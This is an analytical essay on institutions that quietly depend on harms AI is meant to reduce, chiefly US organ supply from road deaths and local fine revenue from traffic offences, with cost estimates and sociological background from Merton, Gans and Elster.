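# Institutions that depend on the harms AI is meant to remove

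## What it means for an institution to depend on a harm

About 16% of organ donations in the United States between 1994 and 2014 came from motor vehicle accidents, according to federal figures in Fortune's *If driverless cars save lives, where will we get organs* (2014). If automated vehicles prevent most crashes, transplant surgeons will have fewer organs unless they find another source.

Many institutions similarly depend on some failure that nobody defends. Cities collect fines from bad drivers, and some occupations exist to correct errors. Companies and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce many of these failures. Where the AI works, it also reduces what the institutions got from the failures, such as fine revenue or work.

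An institution's dependence on a harm has four parts. The *target harm* is the failure, injury or loss that someone deploys an AI system to reduce. That harm supplies a *dependent benefit*, such as organs, revenue or paid work. Someone would be worse off without the benefit, and nobody has arranged a substitute. A *dependency* is the causal link between the harm and the benefit, so less of the target harm means less of the dependent benefit unless a substitute is found.

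The conditions about reliance and substitutes exclude many institutions that gain from a harm. A town that collects speeding fines but pays them into a reserve it never plans to spend has income from bad driving but does not depend on it. A town that spends its fines every year does not depend on bad driving either if a law automatically raises property tax whenever fines fall, because the substitute is already in place.

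A dependency is *quiet* when it appears neither in the institution's stated purpose nor in the accounts of the people removing the harm. Transplantation's dependence on road deaths is quiet in both respects. In *Organ transplants exceeded 48,000 in 2024*, an announcement from HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the US transplant network, the network's board president, Richard Formica, described its task as doing "as many transplants as possible with the gifts entrusted to us". His description doesn't mention how the donors died. People who study automated vehicles count the injuries avoided. Michigan Public's *Study* (2026), a news report on one such piece of research, puts these at up to one million in the US over a decade. Neither group is hiding the link, which falls outside the job each one reports on. A quiet dependency also need not be secret, since journalists were already writing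 about driverless cars and organ supply in 2014.

### A simple accounting

Suppose an AI system removes N units of a target harm. Then:

Gain = N × (value of avoiding one unit of harm)

Loss = N × yield × (1 − replacement share) × (value of one unit of benefit)

The *yield* is the amount of dependent benefit that one unit of harm produces, for example organ donors per road death. The *replacement share* is the fraction of the lost benefit that other sources make up after the harm falls, so a share of 1 means that the total benefit does not fall.

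In an invented example, a system prevents 1,000 deaths, and avoiding each death is worth 100 points. The gain is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 points. One death in ten would have supplied a unit of benefit (a yield of 0.1), each unit is worth 60 points, and other sources replace half of the lost units. The loss is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3,000 points.

The two sides break even when

value of avoiding one unit of harm = yield × (1 − replacement share) × value of one unit of benefit.

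N cancels out, so the scale of the deployment does not affect whether the gain or the loss is larger, provided the other terms stay constant as the harm falls. With the numbers above, a unit of benefit would have to be worth 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 points, or twenty times the value of avoiding a death, for the loss to equal the gain. Break-even is very hard to reach when the yield is low, but much easier when each harm is minor and the yield is high.

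The relevant yield is that of the harms the system removes, which may differ from the average. A braking system that mostly prevents low-speed collisions, in which few people die, will eliminate many crashes but barely reduce the number of organ donors.

The replacement share is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Israni, Zaun and colleagues, shows that the number of deceased donors in the United States roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and that the share who died in motor vehicle accidents was lower in 2024 than in 2014. This growth does not establish the replacement share, because many of the additional donors might have donated even if the roads had stayed as dangerous. In that case, safer roads still reduced the number of organs available.

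When the benefit that depends on a harm is a payment, the payer's saving counts as a gain from preventing the harm. Suppose a billing error causes a customer 5 points of trouble, and the customer then pays a specialist 8 points to fix it. Preventing the error spares the customer both the trouble and the fee, a gain of 13 points. The specialist loses 8, so the net gain is 5. Leaving out the customer's saving would make prevention look like a net loss of 3. The specialist is still 8 points poorer, which the net figure doesn't show.

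The formula leaves out the cost of providing the substitute. It also assumes that a lost benefit should count, which is a moral question. Anyone who thinks it shouldn't can set its value to zero.

### Where the boundaries lie

A *perverse incentive* is a reward that leads an institution to preserve or increase the harm it should be reducing. An institution can depend on a harm without having such an incentive. Transplant surgeons, for example, receive organs from road deaths, but they do not design cars or set speed limits. The sociologist Herbert Gans gives a harder case in *The Positive Functions of Poverty* (1972). Farms in the American South depended on poverty for a cheap workforce. Some southern states then cut off welfare payments during the summer, when the farms needed workers. Public bodies that existed to relieve poverty were now enforcing it for the farms' sake, so the dependency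 had also become a perverse incentive. A dependency becomes a perverse incentive when the benefit changes the conduct of someone who controls the harm. Whether this happens with fines and policing is an empirical question.

The boundary between dependencies and side effects is less obvious. A *side effect* is any change an AI system causes that its stated objective does not mention, so every lost dependent benefit is a side effect. But most side effects come from the method used to remove the harm and have nothing to do with the harm itself. R Street's *The downside of self-driving cars*, a commentary from an American think tank, mentions one loss of each kind. Families could share one driverless car through the day, which by some estimates would halve new-car sales. Insurance premiums would also become much cheaper, and insurers less profitable. One can tell the two losses apart by imagining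 that the harm was removed in some other way, say with better brakes and human drivers. Insurers would still lose premiums, because premiums pay for crashes, so their loss is a dependency. Carmakers would keep most of their sales, because their loss came from sharing. They would still lose some, since some people buy a new car because they have wrecked the old one. Those sales depend on crashes, so carmakers' losses would be partly a dependency and partly a side effect of the method.

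Gans describes how American planners typically put expressways and urban renewal projects in poor neighbourhoods, because no other group would let itself be displaced. The displacement was a *trade-off*: someone weighed, or could have weighed, commuters' convenience against poor people's homes, and chose. But the planners also depended on poverty. They had not made the residents poor, yet they relied on residents too poor and powerless to resist. If poverty had fallen, the same roads would have cost far more or never been built. Whoever chose to displace people can answer for that choice, but nobody is answerable for the money saved because the residents were poor, and that saving is unlikely to have appeared in anybody's budget.

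### Merton, Gans and Elster

Sociologists have argued about useful consequences of this kind since the mid-twentieth century, and most of the vocabulary comes from Robert Merton. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) wanted to stop colleagues from confusing the motives behind a practice with its consequences. A *manifest function* is an intended consequence that helps some person, group or social system to adapt. A *latent function* helps in the same way, but nobody intended or recognises it.

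One of Merton's examples is the Hopi rain ceremony. He suggested that it kept the group together by giving its scattered members a regular occasion to assemble. A meteorologist can confirm that the ceremony doesn't bring rain, but an observer who considers only that will attribute its survival to superstition and overlook its effect on the group.

Merton's other main example is a failure of research design. Investigators at the Western Electric company spent about two and a half years varying the lighting in a factory to see how output responded. Output rose both where they changed the lighting and in the control group, where they did not. They started recording only later how the experiment affected the workers' view of themselves and their relations with one another. Merton argued that the investigators had looked only for the effect they had set out to find. An evaluation of an automated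 vehicle that measures only crashes would likewise miss its other effects.

Merton was writing about practices. Gans applied the idea to poverty, a condition that almost everyone deplores, and listed fifteen functions it performs for Americans who are not poor. Poor people do dirty and dangerous work at low wages. They buy day-old bread and worn-out cars that others no longer want. Poverty creates jobs in policing, penology, social work and public health, and for journalists and social scientists, among whom Gans counted himself. Poor people give the class just above them someone to outrank. Because they vote less than other groups, they make politics more stable.

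Gans then went through the list again looking for alternatives, which is close to estimating a replacement share for each item. Some were easy to find. Employers could automate part of the dirty work and pay decently for the rest, and social workers could counsel the affluent, "as most prefer to do anyway". The status function could survive with much less hardship. Someone has to come last, but people at the bottom could receive 75% of the median income instead of the 40% or less they received then. He thought the political function probably had no substitute. Most of the alternatives he found would take money or power from more affluent people.

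Gans concluded from this that poverty persists partly because it is useful to other groups and partly because replacing its uses would be expensive for them. He said explicitly that he did not mean poverty should or must persist. He thought it would end only when it became troublesome enough for the affluent, or when the poor gained enough power to change the system.

In the first published objection, *Comment on Gans's "The Positive Functions of Poverty"*, Hanson (1973) argued that Gans had shown only that other people benefit from poverty, not that the benefit helps any group or system to adapt, as Merton's definition of a function requires. Gans replied that he had deliberately defined functions by the values of the group concerned. This dispute may matter a great deal for functionalism, but the weaker claim Hanson conceded, that somebody benefits from the harm and would lose the benefit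 if it went away, is enough to show a dependency.

Jon Elster's objection goes deeper, because it concerns the word "persists". A practice may have a useful consequence without existing because of it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, set out the five conditions that Elster laid down in 1983 for a function to explain a practice:

1. The function is an effect of the practice.
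2. It benefits some group.
3. The people who carry on the practice do not intend it.
4. The group does not recognise it, or at least does not recognise the causal link.
5. The effect maintains the practice, through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

Elster's complaint was that people who offer functional explanations usually assume the loop without demonstrating it.

Road deaths fail the fifth condition. Patients gain from them, but a successful transplant does nothing to cause the next crash. Some of the functions Gans lists meet the condition. The summer welfare cut-offs form a visible feedback loop, and affluent voters' resistance to redistribution forms a looser one. Other functions on his list have no such mechanism. Americans enjoy the blues and jazz that came out of southern poverty, but it is hard to believe that anyone stayed poor because others enjoyed the music.

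Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa accept the demand for a mechanism but reject the third and fourth conditions. They point out that almost every recurring consequence is noticed by someone involved, and that even in Merton's own study of corrupt city political machines, the participants knew what they were doing. They prefer to separate the question of why a thing is there from the question of how it works in its present setting. Someone who tightens a screw with a kitchen knife has given the knife a role, but that role doesn't explain why people make knives. Likewise, to call something a dependency is to describe what a harm currently supplies, while leaving open why the harm continues.

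Whether a loop exists still matters to anyone trying to remove the harm, because a loop gives the people who benefit both a reason and a means to resist. Without one, the harm can fall without resistance, and a shortage may be the first sign that an institution depended on it. A loop can also form later. Gans warned in a footnote that if affluent people came to recognise the functions of poverty, many might decide that those functions ought to be intended, to head off a costlier campaign against poverty. On that view, drawing attention to a dependency could help turn it into a perverse incentive.

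### Four kinds of dependency

The cases of interest fall into four kinds, and they differ mainly in what could replace the benefit.

- **Supply of a by-product.** The harm yields a physical thing that someone else needs, as fatal crashes yield organs. Money alone may not produce more of it.
- **Public revenue.** A government collects fines or other penalties from the people who cause the harm. Taxes can replace the money, but then different people pay.
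- **Paid work.** People earn their living by finding, correcting or compensating for errors. Other employment can replace the income, though perhaps not for the same workers or at the same wage.
- **Services kept cheap by other people's mistakes or surrender.** Some customers pay penalty charges or give up something they have already paid for, and the provider uses the proceeds to hold down the price for everyone else. A bank account might carry no monthly fee, for instance, because other account holders run up overdraft charges. If AI helps those customers to stop slipping up, the provider has to find the money elsewhere, most likely from the customers who never slipped.

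## Organs for transplant and deaths on the road

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 made it illegal to pay for a human organ in the United States, so hospitals cannot simply buy replacements for the organs that come from road deaths. The effect of safer roads on the supply of organs therefore depends on how many crash victims become donors and how many other donors could take their place. Researchers have fairly good measurements of how many crash victims donate, but are much less certain how many other donors could replace them. The best evidence on replacement comes from drug overdoses.

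### Why some deaths yield organs

Fewer than 1% of deaths in the United States lead to organ donation, according to *How the Organ Donation Process Works* (2025), an infographic from AOPO, the association of organisations that recover organs. Organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops carrying oxygen to them, so a donor has to die in a hospital, and someone who dies at the roadside cannot donate organs.

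Patients become donors in one of two ways. In *brain death*, the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, but a ventilator supplies oxygen and the heart keeps beating. The organs stay in good condition while the hospital looks for recipients. In *circulatory death*, the patient still has some brain function but has an injury they will not survive. Doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop and declare death. Only then can surgeons begin. If the patient does not die soon enough for the organs to be usable, donation does not go ahead and the patient returns to intensive care, as the American Society of Transplantation's *The truth about organ donation facts behind the headlines* explains. The surgeons who recover the organs take no part in declaring death.

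Head injuries matter because they can destroy the brain and leave the other organs intact. According to *Donorcycles*, an economic study of motorcycle helmet laws (Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Moore, 2010), a rider without a helmet can die in a fairly slow collision that injures only the head. Helmeted riders and people in cars usually die only in much more violent crashes, which damage the organs and stop the heart. Even when a patient is medically suitable, somebody has to consent. In research cited in the study, only 51 to 60% of potential donors became actual donors.

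In 2000, nearly all deceased organ donors in the United States were brain-dead. Donors after circulatory death rose from 118 that year, or 2% of the total, to 8,129 in 2025, or 49%, according to a medical-journal study summarised in HealthDay's *Donation after circulatory death comprises about half of deceased donors* (2026). These donors need not have a head injury, and many are older people who died of natural causes. As their number grows, transplantation relies less on road crashes.

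### Testing the "one in five" figure

The worry that Fortune raised in 2014 spread further after a 2016 Slate article, which R Street Institute's *Self-driving cars could cause a major organ shortage* summarised. About 6,500 Americans a year were dying while waiting for a transplant, and the waiting list had grown from about 65,000 to more than 123,000 people in 18 years. Press coverage usually included the claim that about one in five transplanted organs comes from a car crash death, which also appears in R Street Institute's *Driverless cars may worsen the organ shortage, but science has answers*.

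Dickert-Conlin and colleagues tabulated federal donor records by the circumstances of death. In 1995, road accidents supplied 5.43 deceased donors per million Americans and all other deaths supplied 15.29, so road accidents accounted for 26% of the total. By 2007 the rates were 5.36 and 21.85, and the share from road accidents had fallen to 20%. The share fell because donors from other deaths became more common, while the rate for road accidents barely changed.

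Two other published shares are lower. Fortune's figure is 16% of all organ donations from 1994 to 2014. If those include living donors, that would explain at least part of the gap. Futurism's *Self-Driving Cars Will Save Lives, But Will They Cause Organ Shortages?* gives 13.6% of deceased donors, citing the US health department.

The share has fallen since. Israni and colleagues report that donors who died of natural causes rose from 44.6% of the total in 2014 to 55.1% in 2024, and donors who died in accidents not involving vehicles rose from 11.5% to 16.2%. All other causes combined, including road accidents, suicide and homicide, fell from 44% to 29%.

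In 2007 there were 0.040 donors per road death on average. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, put road deaths in 2024 at about 39,000. At the 2007 yield, those deaths would have supplied about 1,560 donors, or 9% of the 16,989 deceased donors in 2024. The yield has probably risen a little with donation after circulatory death, so one in ten is a reasonable guess for the share of deceased donors who now come from road deaths, though the true share could be a few percentage points higher or lower.

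The press figure referred to organs, and road-death donors supply more organs each, on average, than other donors do. *Allocating Scarce Organs* (Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Teltser, 2019) reports that in 2013 an average of 3.85 organs were transplanted from each road-death donor, compared with 2.93 from each other donor. If the same ratio still holds, road-death donors would supply about an eighth of the organs if they were a tenth of the donors.

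### What happened when helmet laws changed

Comparing the number of organ donors before and after roads become safer is not enough to show that safer roads changed it, because medicine and consent rates change at the same time. Repeals of motorcycle helmet laws are closer to an experiment. States have repealed these laws mostly because motorcyclists lobbied for the freedom to ride without a helmet, and the 2019 paper found no sign that organ supply played a part in the debates.

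*Donorcycles* used data from 38 states between 1994 and 2007. Six states repealed laws that required every motorcycle rider to wear a helmet, though Louisiana later reinstated its law. The paper compared the change in organ donor numbers in these states with the change over the same years in states that did not change their laws. Repeal raised the number of donors who died in road accidents by about 10%.

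A universal helmet law prevented 4.37 motorcyclist deaths a year per million residents and reduced organ donors by 0.543 per million. They divided the second figure by the first and found that each additional death after a repeal produced 0.124 donors, or 0.33 organs at 2.7 transplanted organs per donor. The often-repeated statement that each helmetless death saves a third of a life assumes that every transplanted organ saves a life, so they present it as an upper bound.

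They estimated that repealing every remaining helmet law nationwide would kill 677 more motorcyclists a year and that those deaths would supply 227 organs from 84 donors. Because the deaths would far outnumber the organs, repeal would not save lives on balance, and they do not argue that it would. They recommend only that cost-benefit analyses of helmet laws include the effect on organ supply, which existing analyses left out.

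Several checks support a causal reading. Repeal had no detectable effect on the number of donors who died in other ways. Nearly all of the increase was among men, who make up over 90% of motorcyclists killed, and it was largest among men aged 18 to 34. With victims of non-vehicle accidents as the comparison group, however, the overall effect shrank from 0.54 to 0.31 donors per million and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, though the effect among young men barely changed. The link therefore seems real, but the exact figure of 0.124 is less certain.

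Big motorcycle rallies bring thousands of extra riders to one area for a few days. Cron and colleagues found 21% more organ donors in the surrounding regions during rallies than in the weeks before and after. A study of Michigan, which relaxed its helmet law in April 2012, found no significant rise in donors. But Michigan has about ten million residents, so the helmet-law estimate predicts only about five extra donors a year there, and ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide an increase that small.

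The helmet data also show how much the number of donors depends on which deaths a safety measure prevents. In 2007, 12.4% of helmetless motorcyclists who died became donors, compared with 3.5% of everyone else who died on the road. Between 1994 and 2007, the death rate fell by 20% in other vehicles but nearly doubled among motorcyclists. That may be why the number of donors from road deaths held steady even though the roads as a whole became safer. Automated cars could repeat the pattern. They cannot stop a motorcyclist from losing control on an empty road, so motorcyclists may make up a growing share of the remaining deaths.

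### Who gains from an extra organ

When repeal increased the local supply of organs, more people joined the local waiting list. The US system divides the country into 58 donation areas, each with its own list, and at that time usually offered an organ to local patients first. The 2019 paper found that for every extra organ in an area, about five more candidates joined that area's list.

Most of the patients added to the waiting list were not newly ill. Patients may register in more than one area. Only about 6% do so at any one time, but people who did so at some point accounted for roughly two thirds of the additions. About 43% of the additions came from outside the area, compared with 22% of registrations normally. People who register in several areas are more likely to have a job and some college education, and less likely to be on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income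 people. Some of the benefit from a local supply of organs therefore goes to patients who can afford to travel for a transplant. Average waiting times did not measurably fall.

The second response was that fewer living people donated. A patient who expects to get a kidney from a deceased donor has less reason to accept one from a friend, and donations from friends and acquaintances fell by the largest percentage. The paper's preferred estimate is that repeal added 3.5 transplanted organs per million residents and reduced living-donor transplants by 1.9 per million.

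Transplants from living donors tend to last longer, so kidney patients gained less than the number of extra organs suggests. For livers, hearts, lungs and pancreases, which living people can rarely or never give, the paper found some evidence that more of the transplants succeeded.

If the same responses work in reverse, safer roads would harm patients less than the number of lost organs implies, because living donors might replace about half of the loss, going by the ratio of 1.9 to 3.5. But the fall in living donation took about four years to appear after a repeal, and nobody has shown that living donation rises when supply shrinks. Living donors would also bear part of the harm, since they have to undergo surgery and give up a kidney.

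### The fall in overdose deaths

A much larger test began in 2022, when overdose deaths in the United States peaked. Overdose victims had become an important source of organs during the opioid epidemic because, like crash victims, they tended to be young and otherwise fairly healthy. The decline in deaths after the peak took away part of the organ supply.

*The Evolving Kidney Donor Pool Shaping Outcomes in Graft Survival* (Kaufman, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) reports from national records that the number of donors who had died of overdoses fell 24%, from 2,714 in 2023 to 2,065 in 2024. The total number of deceased donors still rose, from 16,336 to 16,989, because the number of other donors increased by 1,302, about twice the fall in overdose donors.

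The number of other donors was already rising before overdoses fell, so this does not amount to a replacement share of more than 100%. The share depends on how fast that number would have grown anyway. The table applies three assumptions about this growth to the figures in Kaufman and colleagues. There were actually 14,924 other donors in 2024.

| Assumed growth without the fall in overdoses | Expected other donors, 2024 | Share of the 649 lost donors replaced |
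|---|---|---|
| Same percentage growth as in 2023 (9.7%) | 14,942 | None |
| Average percentage growth, 2018–2023 (7.9% a year) | 14,697 | About 35% |
| Average yearly increase, 2018–2023 (861 donors) | 14,483 | About 68% |

So the replacement share may have been anywhere from zero to about two thirds, and one year of data can't narrow that range much. On the least favourable assumption, a trend unrelated to overdoses still raised the total, which would have risen by about 650 more if overdose donors had stayed at their 2023 level. In all of these cases, there were more transplants than the year before.

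The mix of donors also changed. The number of donors aged 65 or over rose from 1,494 to 2,124 in one year, while the number under 55 fell by about 600. The number of people who donated after circulatory death rose from 5,894 to 7,284. Surgeons grade kidneys with the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a percentile score in which a higher number means the kidney is likely to fail sooner. The share of donors in the worst band, from 86 to 100, rose from 16.6% in 2023 to 22.5% in 2024 and 26.9% in early 2025.

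Partly for this reason, kidney transplants grew more slowly than the number of donors. The number of donors grew by 4.0% in 2024, while transplants of single kidneys from deceased donors grew by only about 1.4%, based on a comparison of the 2024 figures with those in the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* by Israni, Zaun and colleagues.

Transplanted kidneys also became more likely to fail early. Excluding patients who died with a working kidney, 97.6% of kidneys transplanted between 2018 and 2022 were still working after 180 days, compared with 97.0% of those transplanted in the first half of 2024. That is about 60 more early failures per 10,000 transplants. Kidneys from overdose victims had a 27% lower risk of early failure than other kidneys, after adjustment for age, illness and several other factors. After Kaufman and colleagues adjusted for donor, recipient and transplant characteristics,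 the difference between 2024 and earlier years was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the change in donors explains much of the decline.

The same would probably happen if road deaths fell sharply. Counting donors alone would miss part of the loss, since an organ from a 68-year-old with high blood pressure is an imperfect replacement for one from a 25-year-old motorcyclist. A replacement share adjusted for organ quality would be lower than any figure in the table. On the evidence so far, the loss would still be modest, because 97.0% is not a bad outcome for patients whose alternative is usually dialysis.

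### The fall in donors in 2025

The number of deceased donors fell in 2025. HealthDay's figures for the two routes add up to 16,545, about 440 fewer than in 2024. The main explanation experts have offered is loss of public trust, not safer roads. That year federal investigators and newspapers described cases in which staff kept preparing patients for donation even though the patients showed signs of awareness. Some people then removed themselves from donor registries, according to HealthDay's *Mistrust fuels drop in deceased organ donations kidney transplants*. Kidney transplants fell, though an increase of about 100 in transplants from living donors partly offset the drop. Total organ transplants still rose slightly, to just over 49,000.

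Mistrust may not fully explain the decline. The alarming cases mostly involved donation after circulatory death, so mistrust would probably have reduced that kind of donation first. But it continued to grow, by about 850 donors, while donors after brain death fell from 9,705 to 8,416. A continued fall in overdose deaths may have reduced the number of young brain-dead patients. Hospitals may also be using the circulatory route for some patients they would once have kept on a ventilator until brain death. These explanations are guesses, and the donor totals alone can't confirm them or rule them out.

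Trust in organ donation affects what share of the organs from crashes can be replaced, because most proposals for replacing them rely on more people agreeing to donate. Many rely on donation after circulatory death in particular. A scandal could remove a few hundred donors in a year, about as many as a very large improvement in road safety would.

### What 10,000 fewer road deaths would cost

If automated vehicles prevented 10,000 road deaths a year, they would cut the US total by about a quarter. At the 2007 rate of 0.040 donors per death, there would be 400 fewer organ donors a year. At the 2013 rate of 3.85 organs per donor, that would mean 1,540 fewer organs.

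Current figures change the answer surprisingly little. If road deaths supply a tenth of today's donors, they supply about 1,700 a year from 39,000 deaths, a yield of 0.044. The average donor now provides fewer organs than in 2013, 2.66 compared with 3.08, because donors are older and circulatory donation yields less. If road-death donors still provide about 25% more than average, each gives about 3.3 organs. Then:

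Donors lost = 10,000 × 0.044 = 440

Organs lost = 440 × 3.3 ≈ 1,450

That would be 3.4% of the 42,048 organs that surgeons transplanted from deceased donors in 2024. The total number of donors grew by more than 440 that year. If road deaths ended entirely, about 5,600 organs, or 13%, would be lost, before counting any replacements.

If every organ saves one life, as *Donorcycles* assumed, preventing 10,000 road deaths would lead to 1,450 more deaths among patients if none of the lost organs were replaced. There would be about 940 more at a replacement share of 35%, and about 460 more at 68%. Even with no replacement, the gain is nearly seven times the loss, so a transplanted organ would have to be worth nearly seven times as much as a prevented road death for the two to balance. Among helmetless motorcyclists, who have the highest measured organ yield, it would have to be worth three times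 as much.

Nearly every simplification in this calculation overstates the loss of transplants or understates the gain from fewer crashes. One recipient sometimes needs two organs, and AOPO counts 39,505 recipients from 16,988 donors in 2024, or 2.3 per donor. Many kidney patients who miss a transplant survive on dialysis, although usually with a worse quality of life. The calculation also leaves out people who are injured in crashes but survive. Around 10,000 crash victims arrive at emergency rooms every day, according to a neurosurgeon quoted in CleanTechnica's *Car crashes are a public health crisis autonomous cars are the cure* (2025), and crashes are the leading cause of spinal cord injury. How to weigh patients' losses against preventing a death is a moral question, but only a very strange answer would make the losses outweigh the gains.

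### What robotaxis have changed so far

The system that could bring about such a fall exists on a small scale. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. They had covered 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company compared their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. It counted three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 it estimated human drivers would have had over the same distance. There were 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

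These are the company's own figures, but they rest on legally required crash reports that other researchers can check. In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper still argued in a Bloomberg article, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, that nobody knew whether robotaxis were safer. An independent study has since supported the main claim. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

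Neither source gives a separate result for deaths, which are too rare over these distances to compare reliably. Organ supply depends on deaths, so a percentage reduction in injuries can't go straight into the formula. Still, Waymo has reduced the number of donors by at most about two so far. That is how many the 55 serious crashes it avoided would have produced if every one had killed someone, and most would have killed nobody.

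The effect is tiny because robotaxis account for so little driving. During the period IIHS studied, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, while people in the same places drove about 222 billion. Robotaxis would need to replace a substantial share of ordinary driving before transplant programmes could detect any change. That leaves years to develop other sources of organs.

### Where other organs could come from

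Better preservation has already done the most to increase the supply of organs. Surgeons used to put a kidney or liver on ice and transplant it as quickly as they could. They can now connect it to a machine that pumps warm, oxygenated fluid through it, which keeps it in better condition and lets them check whether it works. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose researchers carried out the study of circulatory donation, credits these machines with making heart transplants after circulatory death possible in the United States from 2019. Regulators approved similar machines for livers in 2021, and more livers then became available. The machines may also let surgeons use organs from donors they would once have turned down, according to NYU Langone's *As the Donor Pool Grows & More Lifesaving Transplants Become Possible*.

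A more controversial technique, *normothermic regional perfusion*, restores blood flow inside the body after doctors have declared death. In 2024, the 279 donors treated with its most extensive form, which covers the chest as well as the abdomen, provided an average of 3.86 organs each, compared with 1.79 from circulatory donors without the technique. Surgeons probably choose the most promising donors for it, so the method probably doesn't account for the whole difference. But 5,768 circulatory donors that year were not treated with it, and one more usable organ from each would roughly replace the organs that now come from road deaths.

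Critics object that doctors declare these patients dead because circulation has stopped for good, and surgeons then start it again. Stein (2026), in *A new policy could help solve the U.S. organ shortage*, reports that new guidelines are meant to protect donors during the procedure, but that some bioethicists are not satisfied with them. After the events of 2025, a technique that produces more organs from each donor could still reduce the total supply if it frightened enough people off the registry.

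Hospitals could also use more of the organs they already recover. In 2024 surgeons removed 11,244 organs for transplant that nobody received, including more than a quarter of the kidneys recovered. Many were in poor condition, so only some could have helped a patient. But 10,000 fewer road deaths would mean about 1,450 fewer organs, and using one in eight of the unused organs would nearly make up for that.

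Under *opt-out consent*, the law treats everyone as a willing donor unless they have said otherwise. Dickert-Conlin and colleagues cite a 2006 comparison in which countries with opt-out rules had donation rates 25 to 30% higher than similar countries without them. If the law caused the whole difference, an American opt-out law would add over 4,000 donors a year, about ten times the loss in the example. That is a big assumption, since countries that adopt such laws may differ in other ways, such as how well their hospitals identify donors. In 2003, legislators in California and New Mexico proposed opt-out consent only for motorcyclists who died without a helmet, but both bills failed.

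Pig kidneys could eventually make kidney patients much less dependent on human deaths. Surgeons in Boston first transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living person in March 2024, and a clinical trial began in the United States in 2025. But a trial treats dozens of patients, while surgeons transplant over 20,000 kidneys from deceased donors every year, so pig kidneys are still a promising experiment and can't yet count towards the replacement share.

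Heart and lung patients have the fewest alternatives because they can't wait on dialysis and living donors are almost never an option. Circulatory donation also helps them less than it helps others. According to Israni and colleagues, it supplied 30.5% of transplanted kidneys from deceased donors in 2024, but only 17.1% of hearts and 13% of lungs. About half of road-death donors in 2013 provided a heart, compared with just over a quarter of all deceased donors in 2024. An average replacement share for all organs would therefore be too optimistic for these patients, and a transplant programme preparing for safer roads would benefit from estimating a separate share for each organ.

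## Public revenue from fines and other penalties

A legislature sets a speeding fine to make people slow down. A city council comes to depend on the fine when it assumes that next year's revenue will be similar to last year's and commits the money to salaries. Suppose a town budgets for 10,000 tickets at $100 each. If drivers then commit half as many offences, the fine has worked as intended, but the town is $500,000 short. Taxes on cigarettes and liquor have the same problem, as the non-profit policy group Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) points out, because they raise less money when they deter more people from buying.

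Local officials often turned to fines because they had few other ways to increase revenue. Every US state restricts how its cities and counties can raise money. Starting in the 1970s, many states cut property taxes, and both the states and the federal government reduced their aid to localities.

What a government receives from fines is the product of four numbers:

Revenue = offences × share of offences ticketed × fine × share of fines collected

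Safer driving lowers fine revenue only by reducing the number of offences. To recover the lost revenue, a government can ticket a larger share of the remaining offences, charge more for each one, or pursue unpaid fines harder. It can also raise a tax, since a dollar of tax buys as much as a dollar of fines. Transplant programmes have no such easy substitute for donated organs.

### How much of cities' car revenue comes from violations

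Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, asked the 25 largest US cities how much revenue they collected from cars. Its article *How Driverless Cars Could Be a Big Problem for Cities* puts the total at nearly $5 billion in fiscal 2016, or about $129 per resident. New York collected $1.2 billion. San Francisco collected the most per resident, at $512, while Houston and Jacksonville had very little car revenue to lose.

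Most of this money does not depend on bad driving. The total includes parking fees, fuel taxes and vehicle registration, which careful drivers pay too. Driverless cars could still reduce all three, because a shared electric car uses no petrol and can leave the city centre instead of parking there. That loss would be a side effect of the new vehicles, since cities would keep this income if human drivers stopped making mistakes. Speeding fines, however, would disappear under any successful attempt to stop speeding.

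Traffic citations brought in an average of $8.5 million per city, or about $210 million across all 25, roughly 4% of the total. Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C., each reported around $100 million or more from speed and red-light cameras. Including this camera revenue brings the share from driving offences to about a tenth. Parking tickets would raise it further, though meter payments may offset some of the lost ticket revenue if drivers stop parking illegally.

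US local governments collected $8.3 billion in fines and forfeitures in 2022, according to census figures analysed by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. That was $24.77 per resident and 0.38% of their general revenue. Losing all revenue from fines would be a minor problem for a typical local government.

### Places that live on fines

A few hundred governments depend much more on fines. The Reason Foundation also examined audited accounts for fiscal 2023 and found 275 cities and counties that collected more than ten cents in fines for every dollar of general revenue. General revenue here is mostly taxes and excludes fines. In 13 cities, fines were at least as large as general revenue. Most of these places are small, and many are in Louisiana, Georgia and Tennessee. The table shows the five that the foundation studied closely.

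| Place | Fines, fiscal 2023 | Share of total revenue | Fines per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulan, Georgia | $426,447 | 49.0% | $554 |
| Henderson, Louisiana | $1,510,945 | 41.6% | $847 |
| Stringtown, Oklahoma | $388,695 | 41.4% | $955 |
| Turner County, Georgia | $5,615,457 | 35.9% | $712 |
| Seat Pleasant, Maryland | $4,206,572 | 24.7% | $926 |

All but Seat Pleasant lie on a major highway, so many of the people who pay are passing through. Seat Pleasant, just outside Washington, relies on cameras.

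A government that gets a large share of its revenue from fines does not always depend on them to the same extent. Henderson's mayor has defended the town's tickets partly by saying it has few other resources. But its fund balances grew by about $1 million in fiscal 2023, equal to two thirds of its fine revenue. The town could have collected that much less in fines and still covered its spending for the year.

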